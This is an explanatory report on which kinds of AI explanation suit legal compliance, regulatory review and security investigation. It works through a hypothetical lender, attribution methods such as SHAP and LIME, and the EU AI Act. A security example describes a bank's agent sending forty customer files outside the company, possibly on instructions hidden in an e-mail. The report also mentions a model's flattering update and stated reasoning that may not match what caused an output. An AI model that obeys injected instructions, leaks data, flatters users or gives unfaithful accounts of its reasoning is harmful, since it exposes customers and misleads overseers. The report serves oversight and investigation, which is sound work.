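# What kinds of explanation different AI oversight purposes require

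## Who asks AI systems for explanations, and what evidence exists

AI oversight means holding people to account for the AI systems they build and use, and much of it consists of asking for explanations. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use AI to sort applications, flag fraud and carry out office work. Even the engineers who built the more complex systems often cannot trace an output back to its causes, but law, supervision and security still require some account of those outputs. An unsuccessful loan applicant, an official inspecting the bank and an engineer investigating a data theft all want explanations, but a document that satisfies one of them may be useless to the other two.

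People who ask AI systems for explanations differ in their *oversight purpose*, the reason they want to hold the system to account. Three such purposes are legal compliance, regulatory review and security investigation, and a single company can face all three in the same month.

### One lender, three questions

A hypothetical lender takes loan applications online and scores each one with a credit-scoring model trained on past loans. It refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. The lender also runs an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by choosing and taking actions, such as calling software tools. The agent is built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and it reads customers' e-mails, looks up their files and sends replies.

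An applicant who is refused a loan may ask why. The purpose of explanation here is *legal compliance*, meaning meeting a duty set by law, in this case chiefly the duty to give an affected person the reasons for a decision. She wants reasons specific to her own case, not the model's average accuracy, in words she can use to contest the refusal or to apply again with a better chance.

In a *regulatory review*, a public authority or appointed assessor examines whether a model or a whole system is fit for use. A banking supervisor, for example, considers thousands of current and future applicants, so a good explanation of one refusal is little evidence that the model is fit for use.

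A *security investigation* reconstructs a suspected attack, misuse or harmful malfunction and its cause. If the agent sends forty customer files to an address outside the company, the investigator needs to know which e-mails came in, which tools the agent called, whose permissions it used, and which files it sent. The cause is probably unrelated to the credit-scoring model. An attacker may have hidden instructions in an e-mail, or an employee may have widened the agent's access the week before.

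### Five kinds of evidence

The lender can draw on five kinds of evidence, and only one of them comes from analysing the model.

A *model-level explanation* is an account of how a model turns inputs into outputs. An analyst obtains it by analysing or probing the model. It could show that two missed payments pulled an applicant's score below the cut-off, but not whether she really missed them or whether a member of staff later overrode the score.

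*Stated reasoning* is the text in which a language model gives its reasons, before or after it answers. The model generates this text in the same way as everything else it writes, so the text may or may not match what produced the answer. People easily mistake it for a model-level explanation because it reads like one. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. If the agent wrote, just before sending the files, that it was following instructions in a customer's e-mail, the investigator has a good lead but not yet a proven cause.

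A *log* is a time-stamped record of events, made automatically while a system runs, and a *trace* is the linked log entries of one run or case, from first input to last action. A trace could show that an agent opened a file at 02:14 and sent it at 02:15, but not why the model chose to do so. It also leaves out any event that nobody set the system to record. Language models make such records more valuable. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, points out that these models pick each next word partly by a random draw, so the same input can produce different outputs. If an investigator later gives the agent the same e-mails, it may well not send the file again.

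*Technical documentation* describes what a system is for, how its makers built and trained it, and what limits they know of. It can show what the makers intended and checked, but not what the system did on a particular occasion, and it becomes outdated when someone changes the system without updating the document.

*Test results* measure how a system performs on a chosen set of cases. They could show how often the scoring model turns down people who would have repaid, and whether that rate differs between groups, but not why it refused any one applicant. They also hold only for conditions like those of the test, so results from borrowers in good economic years may not apply to borrowers in a recession. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that accuracy figures always come with details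 of the test method and a realistic test set that represents expected use.

Much supervision relies on evidence of these last types. In November 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) lists testing, documentation and auditability, oversight of outside suppliers, and internal audit as forms of assurance, meaning evidence that controls keep working. It also distinguishes between the kinds of system our lender runs. Existing principles for managing model risk still cover models that neither generate content nor act as agents, which would include a conventional scoring model. The new framework focuses more on generative systems and agents. It treats technical sophistication as a poor guide to risk, since a simple rule-based agent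 authorized to start transactions could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks.

### Explainability and interpretability

Requirements and guidance rarely name the five kinds of evidence explicitly. They tend to call for "explainability" or "interpretability", and official bodies disagree on what these words mean.

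Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which one can explain to a human why a model produced its output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that output. An interpretable model is therefore also explainable, but the reverse does not hold, because an analyst may give an adequate account of a model's behaviour without being able to follow its workings.

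NIST uses the two words in almost the opposite way to the Financial Stability Institute. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which answers "how", and interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of what the system is designed to do, which answers "why". The reversal is inexact because NIST's interpretability also includes what the output means to the user, which neither of the Institute's terms covers. NIST adds a third term, transparency, for "what happened", which is close to what the investigator at the lender wants to know. A successor to the framework, released on 9 December 2026, is still a draft (NIST, 2026), and existing policies quote the 2023 definitions.

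Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find no commonly agreed definition of explainability and collect several competing ones. US regulators have defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD's principles focus on the affected person and call for easy-to-understand information about how the outcome came about.

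If a supervisor requires the lender's model to be "interpretable" in NIST's sense, a clear description of why the model recommended refusal may be enough, but in the Financial Stability Institute's sense the lender would have to make the model's workings intelligible, which nobody can do for some models. It is safer to settle which question the requirement is meant to answer before anyone produces evidence. How much explanation is enough also needs to be settled, because a supervisor's finding may well be "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it, with the threshold depending on the context and on who is assessing.

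### Readable models and models explained afterwards

Some models can be read directly. Suppose the lender scored applicants with a points table. Everyone starts at 500 points, gains 1 for each €1,000 of yearly income, loses 30 for each recent missed payment, and loses 2 for each percentage point of income that goes on existing debts. The cut-off is 480. Our applicant earns €34,000, has missed two payments and spends 20% of her income on debts, so her score is

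500 + 34 − 60 − 40 = 434.

That sum is the exact explanation. It also yields a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Without the missed payments, she would have scored 494 and got the loan. If they had stayed on her record and the same share of her income had gone on debts, she would have needed an income of €80,000 to get it.

Points tables are among the models that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call inherently interpretable. Others include decision trees, which reach a result through a series of if-then questions, and generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input. In deep neural networks, by contrast, a very large number of parameters interact in ways that no one can reduce to readable rules. To explain these networks, analysts apply *post hoc* techniques, which probe the model after it has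 produced its output. They may try changed inputs to look for a counterfactual, or use *feature attribution*, which divides the model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed.

A post hoc explanation is an estimate and can be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, among other weaknesses, that the explanation may not represent the model's actual decision, that a small change in the input may produce a drastically different explanation, and that there is no universally accepted measure for telling a correct explanation from an incorrect one. A misleading explanation can also look plausible. An applicant can check the lender's arithmetic if the lender uses the points table, but with a neural network she has to trust both the lender's model and its method of explaining the model.

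Using only readable models may be the right remedy for some decisions, but complex models often predict better, and even a readable design becomes hard to follow when it is large. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can understand only up to about seven rules or nodes, far fewer than in a decision tree with hundreds of branches. Readable models are not an option for the agent, because a points table cannot answer a customer's e-mail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may need to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms put adequate safeguards in place.

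Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, and a *global explanation* accounts for the model's overall behaviour. The applicant's sum is local, and the points table is global. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with individual customers. Giving one in place of the other can produce a false answer. Suppose missed payments account for most of the lender's refusals. Another applicant, who has never missed a payment, earns €20,000 and spends 35% of it on debts. He scores 500 + 20 − 70 = 450 and is also refused. A letter telling him that "missed payments are the main reason we refuse loans" would describe the model accurately but give the wrong reason for his refusal.

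### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or assessing individuals' creditworthiness. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the product laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The Act requires logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems, and it gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

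A company's duties under the Act depend on whether it is a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, or a *deployer*, which uses the system. A lender that buys its scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. Answering customers' e-mails is not an Annex III use, so the agent as described is not high-risk and the Act's logging duties do not apply to it. If the lender lets the agent judge who is creditworthy, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then give the lender documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned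 into a high-risk one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter.

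If the lender's scoring model is lawfully in service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

The same regulation strengthens the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office generally supervises a system when its provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It may order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. If the lender bought its agent from the developer of the language model, the AI Office would normally supervise that developer, while a national authority would supervise the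 lender as deployer.

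## Choosing an explanation to fit the question asked

The EU AI Act obliges a lender to explain some of its decisions, but Burden, Steghöfer and Kühl (2025) observe that it sets no concrete technical requirements, so the lender has to choose the technique and the evidence. Common practice is a poor guide to that choice. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability methods. More than half wanted to find patterns in data, and more than half wanted to debug a model, but only three (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal.

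A better approach is to answer six questions before producing an explanation. The early answers rule out most of the available evidence, and the later ones affect how much of the rest can be used and who may see it.

### Six questions, in order

The right explanation depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) finds that US law and custom oblige human decision-makers to explain themselves under three conditions: the decision affects someone else, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. An explanation that nobody can act on is therefore hard to justify. If the refused applicant wants to contest the decision, she needs the data the lender used as well as its reasons, because the "missed" payment may be one she made. If she wants to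 reapply, she needs a counterfactual about something she can change. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) adds that a counterfactual about something she cannot change, such as her sex, may still help to reveal discrimination.

The next step is to decide whether the question concerns one event, a pattern over many cases, or a mechanism. For a single decision, Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases got different decisions. Suppose two applicants have each missed two payments and spend 20% of their income on debts, but one earns €79,000 and the other €80,000. On the lender's points table, the higher income earns one more point, so they score 479 and 480. Only the second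 applicant gets a loan, because the cut-off is 480.

A question about a pattern requires test results, since some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate. A question about mechanism may concern how the trained model works or how it came to work that way. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish the two because an account of which factors made a transaction look suspicious does not show how the model learned to weight them. Explaining that requires information about the training data and the goal that training rewarded.

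The choice of explanation also depends on how strong the evidence must be and who has to produce it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that the law on human decisions varies on both points. Under US product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a poor design whatever its reasons were, so its explanation is irrelevant. In most discrimination cases, the complainant must offer some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself, but in employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group can be enough. Such statistics can be grounds for requiring an explanation, but they cannot establish blame or innocence for a particular decision. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, while an engineer can suspend an agent's e-mail access on much weaker evidence.

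The choice also depends on how soon the explanation is needed. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, while a crash investigator needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making, which would overwhelm the driver. For urgent decisions about people, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends in *What are the contextual factors?* giving priority to explaining the consequences for the person and the safety of the system. Having more time helps only if someone kept the records. A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis months later, but an AI system stores nothing about its decisions unless someone designed it to.

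The party giving the explanation may also have an interest in the result. A lender explaining its own refusal may want to avoid a complaint, and a supplier investigating its own agent may want to avoid liability. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) points out that infinitely many explanations fit any decision, but only one matches the process behind it, and the recipient may be unable to tell whether she has been given that one. An interested party can therefore pick the least embarrassing explanation that fits. The remedy is to prefer evidence that someone else can check, such as the original inputs, access to query the model, or tests by an outsider. If a party cannot produce information it should have had, a court may draw inferences against it.

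The last step is to settle what must stay confidential. Confidentiality usually limits only who may see the evidence. An outsider can test whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the race in the input and watching the outcome, without seeing the model's internals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what an incident report should contain from the sensitive material that companies should keep and give investigators on request. Sometimes, though, confidentiality prevents the evidence from being kept at all. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of automated border gates in Europe, which should not generally store personal data, so a rejected traveller may never learn why.

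### Four frameworks compared

Much of this procedure comes from four frameworks with different starting points. Doshi-Velez and colleagues start from the duties of human decision-makers and recommend that, for now, AI systems meet the same standard. They consider this mostly feasible because the law requires an account of how certain factors affected an outcome, not of how signals moved through a brain or a computer. But someone has to name the factors in advance. If the lender never recorded its applicants' ages, it may not be able to find out later whether its model inferred age from their shopping patterns.

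Beaudouin and colleagues start from context, meaning the audience, the possible harm, the law and the operational need. They then examine the technical tools, and finally choose explanations whose benefits exceed their costs. They count seven costs:

- designing the explanation
- losing predictive accuracy
- creating and storing logs
- exposing trade secrets
- undermining security or other policies
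- committing the explainer to the same rule in future
- slowing innovation

This is the broadest of the four frameworks, covering logs and, for serious accidents, source code and training data. Many of the costs are hard to quantify, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest rating them low, medium or high. Comparing costs and benefits this way can help organise a judgement but cannot replace it.

The ICO starts from the person affected. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation:

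- rationale, the reasons for the decision
- responsibility, who runs the system and who can review the decision
- data, what information went into the decision and how
- fairness, what the organisation did to prevent bias
- safety and performance, how accurate, reliable and secure the system is
- impact, what the decision may mean for the person and for society

Each type can cover either how the system is built and run or its outcome in one case. Only the rationale normally depends on a model-level explanation. The lender could supply most of the rest from records, documentation and test results.

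These six types come from *Explaining decisions made with AI*, non-statutory guidance by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Regulations now require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in 2026 (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026).

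Sheh and Monteath start from the model. Their paper first appeared in 2018 and resurfaced on a preprint server in 2026, so it predates today's agents. They sort explanations along three dimensions:

- *Source* is "introspective" if the explanation comes from the process that made the decision, and "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from outside observation.
- *Depth* is "attribute" if the explanation covers how the model used its inputs, and "model" if it also covers how the model arose from training data and background knowledge.
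- *Scope* is "justification" for particular decisions and "teaching" for the system's behaviour more generally.

On the lender's points table, "two missed payments lowered your score by 60 points" is an introspective justification at attribute depth. To reach model depth, the lender would also have to explain why each missed payment lowers the score by 30 points, perhaps because past borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often.

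Sheh and Monteath's scheme is more precise than the ICO's about model-level explanations, but it has no category for a log of which files an agent sent. Its test is also stricter than that of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who would accept an explanation obtained by probing the system from outside if it reliably predicted how changes to the inputs affect the decision. Sheh and Monteath require an explanation of the true process wherever accountability is at stake.

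### Do forensic and compliance uses need the same explanation?

Sheh and Monteath group forensic and compliance uses together and claim that both need introspective explanations at model depth. They make this claim in one short paragraph and give no evidence for it. They also swap two of their labels there, calling "model" a scope and "justification" a depth, though their definitions make the intended meaning clear.

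*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the engineering body IEEE's draft standard, since adopted, on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard sets separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, so a system can score well for one group and badly for another. Certifiers need documents showing how the maker checked the system and, at higher levels, may need source code and details of the training data. Accident investigators need a record of events before and during the accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decision process. The working group based this division on judgement rather than an experiment, but the paper gives reasons for treating the groups differently.

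Investigating why the lender's agent sent forty customer files to an outside address requires a different explanation from the one the refused applicant needs. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of such incidents into three groups. System factors include training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the agent's tools and any hostile text it reads, and cognitive errors include misunderstanding a request. They treat each possible cause as a hypothesis to test against activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. Even a perfect account of the model would not show who sent a malicious e-mail or who widened the agent's access. The refused applicant does not need the model's training history to contest a wrongly recorded payment.

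Sheh and Monteath are right, more narrowly, that a record of events may leave the cause open. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that event recorders in some driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. Some causes lie in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Logs of conversations could have shown the flattery but not that cause. An investigator should therefore start with the events and ask for an explanation at model depth when the remaining hypotheses concern the model.

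### A scheme that scores the techniques

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, propose a more systematic way to choose a technique. Their example is a bank's fraud model that has 200 milliseconds to assess a card payment and can block it automatically. They score five techniques for compliance, users and developers, and recommend three of them in tiers. SHAP, a feature attribution method, runs on every transaction. Counterfactuals are for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. Once a week, the bank extracts if-then rules that approximate the whole model for audits.

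Reserving the slower techniques for the cases that need them is sensible, but the scores only weakly support the particular choices. Mestre and colleagues rated each technique from 1 to 5 on seven properties, using existing literature and expert judgement. They conducted no user study, collected no new data and used a representative profile of a bank instead of a specific deployment.

The compliance score is 0.6 times auditability plus 0.4 times traceability. For SHAP this gives

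0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.40,

which counts as "Medium". Because the fraud model acts without prior human approval, Mestre and colleagues then multiply every technique's compliance score by 1.15. SHAP rises to 3.91 and becomes "High", although nothing about SHAP has changed.

SHAP's first place also depends heavily on its efficiency rating of 4. Mestre and colleagues combine the three scores into an overall utility, which ranges only from 3.52 to 3.90 across the techniques, and divide it by a cost based on the efficiency rating. If SHAP's efficiency rating were 3, the same formulas would put it level with counterfactuals.

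"Compliance" in this scheme mostly means what an auditor wants. Counterfactuals score only 2.40 for compliance before the multiplier, even though Mestre and colleagues recommend them for supporting customers' rights under data protection law. The scheme has no score for security investigators, and none of the five techniques is a log, although the study lists tamper-evident logs among the needs of compliance officers. The scheme may help a bank compare model-level techniques once the bank has used the six questions to establish that it needs one.

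The table applies the questions to the lender's three oversight purposes.

| Purpose | Question | Unit | Evidence | Standard of proof | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Why did the lender refuse me, and what can I do about it? | One decision | The applicant's data, a local explanation, a counterfactual, and a record of any human override | The reasons match what produced this decision; in a civil dispute, more likely than not | Giving the model's usual reasons instead of this applicant's |
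| Regulatory review | Is the model fit for this use? | A pattern over many cases, and sometimes the mechanism | Test results, technical documentation, and global explanations | Results from representative cases meet the assessor's threshold | Treating a good explanation of a few decisions as proof of overall fitness |
| Security investigation | What happened, and what caused it? | One event or a chain of events | Logs and traces, access records, tool information, and model-level analysis if the cause may lie in the model | One hypothesis fits the records and its rivals do not; less is enough for urgent containment | Accepting the agent's stated reasoning as the cause |

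## Producing and testing explanations of a model

Where nobody can read a model directly, an analyst has to probe it to produce an explanation and then test how good the result is. The main methods are easiest to compare on one small model. Suppose the lender swaps its points table for a model that computes a risk score from an applicant's credit-card debt, a, and her other loans, b, both in units of €10,000:

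f = 10a + 10b + 20ab

The last term makes each kind of debt add more risk when the other is large. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 25. Our applicant owes €10,000 of each kind, so a = 1, b = 1 and her score is 40. A real model would not have such a short formula, but an analyst could apply the same methods by entering applicants' data and reading their scores.

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

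Shapley values show how much each input contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and a baseline score. They come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on games with several players, and SHAP is the best-known way of computing them for a model. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a baseline, which supplies a value for any input that counts as "absent".
2. For every subset S of the inputs, find v(S), the model's score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the others take their baseline values.
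3. For each input i, find how much v changes when i joins each subset that lacks it, and take a weighted average of those changes.

The formula for the last step is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where φᵢ is the attribution to input i, d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum covers every S that leaves out i. The weights make φᵢ the average change over all the orders in which one could switch the inputs from their baseline values to the applicant's.

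Our model has two inputs, so there are two orders in which to add them. We use a baseline of (0, 0), an applicant with no debts, who scores 0. Adding the card debt first raises the score from 0 to 10, and adding it after the loans raises the score from 10 to 40. These increases of 10 and 30 average 20. The calculation for the loans is the same, so each debt gets an attribution of 20, and the two attributions add up to the full gap of 40.

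The baseline could also be (1, 0), an applicant with the same card debt and no other loans, who scores 10. The card debt then has an attribution of 0, because switching between equal amounts doesn't change the score. The loans have an attribution of 30, because they raise the score from 10 to 40 whichever feature is switched first.

Both answers are correct, but they would give the applicant different ideas of why the lender refused her. In the first, her card debt matters as much as her loans, and in the second it does not matter at all. The model does not determine which baseline to use, so someone has to choose whom to compare her with. The explanation must include that choice, because the numbers mean little without it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, so anyone who reports an attribution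 should report its assumptions too.

Analysts often average over a reference dataset instead of choosing a single baseline, but the attributions then depend on the make-up of that dataset. If half the people in it have no debts and the other half have only €10,000 of card debt, the attributions become 10 and 25.

Analysts must also decide how to handle inputs that tend to go together. They can fill in an absent input without regard to the others, which may create applicants unlike anyone real. Or they can use values typical of people who resemble the applicant in the remaining inputs, but these values are hard to estimate. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two approaches are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent. The number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. To save computing time, programs such as KernelSHAP usually estimate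 Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

Attributions are easy to misread as advice. Card debt received 20 points against the first baseline, but paying it off would lower the applicant's score by 30, from 40 to 10, because it would also remove the interaction with her loans. Attributions describe how the model responds to its inputs. They don't show that card debt causes people to default, because the model may have learned only a correlation.

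### LIME, counterfactuals and surrogate rules

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) shows how the score responds to small changes around one applicant. The analyst generates a few hundred imaginary applicants close to the real one and has the model score them. The analyst then fits a linear formula to those scores, giving the closest applicants the most weight and using a penalty that pushes minor coefficients to zero, and reports the largest coefficients. For our applicant, LIME would give about 30 points per €10,000 for each of the two kinds of debt. These figures can add up to 60, more than her whole score, because they are slopes rather than shares of the score.

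LIME's explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses, and it can be uninformative. If the model outputs only "approve" or "refuse" and refuses an applicant who is far from the cut-off, it also refuses all her imaginary neighbours, so LIME has no difference in outputs to explain. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first finding a nearby point where the decision changes and then running LIME there.

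A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. The analyst decides which inputs may change and how to measure the size of a change, searches for the closest approved case, and runs that case through the model to confirm the approval. Our applicant has to get down to 25 points. She could halve either debt to €5,000 or cut each to €7,200. Which change is smaller depends on the measure. Halving one debt is smaller by total repayment (€5,000 rather than €5,600), but cutting both is smaller by straight-line distance, which squares the changes before adding them.

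A rule-extraction surrogate explains a model globally, using simple rules that approximate its overall behaviour. The analyst runs many applicants through the model, trains a small decision tree to imitate its decisions, and reads the tree as if-then rules. The analyst then measures how often the rules match the model on new applicants. For our lender, the extracted rule might be "refuse anyone whose debts total more than €15,000". This rule correctly predicts the model's decision on our applicant, but not on someone with €20,000 of card debt and no other loans, who scores 20 and gets the loan. Surrogate rules can be useful for an overview of the model, but like any global explanation they may give the wrong reason for a particular refusal.

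### Testing an explanation

All these methods usually return an explanation, even when it is a bad one. An explanation passes a faithfulness test if predictions based on it match what the model does. Counterfactuals are the easiest to test, because the analyst can run the changed case through the model. To test LIME, Yadav and colleagues sample 1,000 points near the applicant and count how often LIME's simple formula and the model give the same decision. To test an attribution, the analyst can check whether changing the highest-ranked inputs moves the score more than changing the low-ranked ones.

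Exact Shapley attributions add up to the gap between the score and the baseline whatever the model, so checking the sum does not test an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) confirmed the sum for 3,240 explanations, with errors no larger than a computer's rounding, but points out that it holds by construction and gives no information about stability. LIME fitted less well. At the median, its formula accounted for 54.5% of the variation in nearby scores, and for a fifth of the explanations it accounted for less than half.

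A stability test repeats the explanation after a change that should make little difference, such as a new random sample, a nearly identical applicant, or a different way of coding the same data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* grouped numerical inputs into bands, as a lender might record an age of 34 as "30 to 39". In one version of the experiment, which used a model retrained on the banded data, the median change in attributions was 0.020 for SHAP and 0.007 for LIME, on a normalised scale. LIME was more stable even though its fit was mediocre, which is a reason to test faithfulness and stability separately.

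Other results are less favourable to SHAP and LIME. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied both methods to a neural network and found that their average robustness scores on two financial datasets fell below 0.50, the study's threshold for high instability. The study therefore left them out of its main analysis. DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through the layers of the network, did much better.

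Analysts can also check whether different methods agree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared overall rankings of inputs for a credit-risk model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them rather differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The top five inputs carried 67.4% of the attribution, so a list of five reasons would omit about a third of it. For single predictions, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

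The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. One assigned our applicant's debts 20 and 20, and the other would assign them 30 and 30. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because two methods can share the same bad assumption.

Explanations also vary between models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP explanations of such models across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but one does so mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. A linear model cannot represent an interaction between two inputs, such as 20ab,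 so it spreads the effect over the separate inputs, and more training data does not remove the difference.

Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but it describes only one version of that model, and the lender should record which model and version it describes. Some inputs are also safer to cite than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used data on credit-card defaults in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their SHAP rank from model to model, while the ranks of other inputs varied. It recommends extra scrutiny before a lender cites an input with an unstable rank to a customer or a regulator.

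### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

These choices matter more when the person making them wants a particular result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, with adversarial ones such as a refused loan. It argues that post hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings.

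They argue that the applicant can use an explanation to contest the refusal or improve her chances only if it is true, but that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, only different ways of summarising how it responds to its inputs. The lender picks the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. So a lender that expects a complaint can pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

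Experiments in the same paper show how much room the lender has:

- Four methods explained one model's prediction for the same person and gave the most weight to different inputs.
- On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. For a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another.
- In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the attribution from one input to another.
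- On a medical dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

These illustrations on small datasets show what a self-interested lender could do, but not how often lenders do it. A supplier can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

Bordt and colleagues do not think that checking the explanations solves the problem, because an examiner must be able to query the model to check them, and with that access she would do better to test the decisions directly instead, for example for discrimination. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give the lender any discretion, it should forbid black-box models for that use and favour inherently interpretable ones.

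The parties' interests may conflict less than this suggests. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The interviewees were divided on whether the bank's and the customer's interests conflicted, leaning slightly towards "no". One thought that a simple, well-framed explanation could resolve any conflict. However, these opinions are little evidence of how a lender behaves once a customer threatens to sue.

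Yadav and colleagues accept that the interests conflict and offer a technical remedy. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes its model without revealing it, and can also fix the explanation settings. Each explanation then comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the customer verify that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, without seeing the model. For standard LIME on neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. These networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so the times may not hold for a large model.

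The proof prevents the lender from switching models or settings after the commitment. It does not show that the lender chose reasonable settings or that the explanation is faithful. Yadav and colleagues say that full trust would also require faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation. The remedy would work better if a regulator, not the lender, chose the method and settings.

Customers might instead pool their explanations and check them against one another's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can take an enormous number of cases. A local explanation applies only to people similar to the applicant, so checking it requires decisions about several such people. If only one applicant in a million is similar enough, a pool of 100,000 will probably contain none. The problem gets worse as the model uses more inputs,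 and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Their proof covers methods such as LIME but not Shapley values, which do not define who counts as similar.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is strongest against treating explanations as proof that a model is fair, since tests on many cases are better evidence of fairness. It is weaker against giving the applicant reasons, because a fairness test would not tell her what to change. A counterfactual also leaves the lender less room to mislead her than an attribution does. If the lender tells her that halving her card debt would get her the loan, and the same model still refuses her after she halves it and nothing else changes, the explanation was false.

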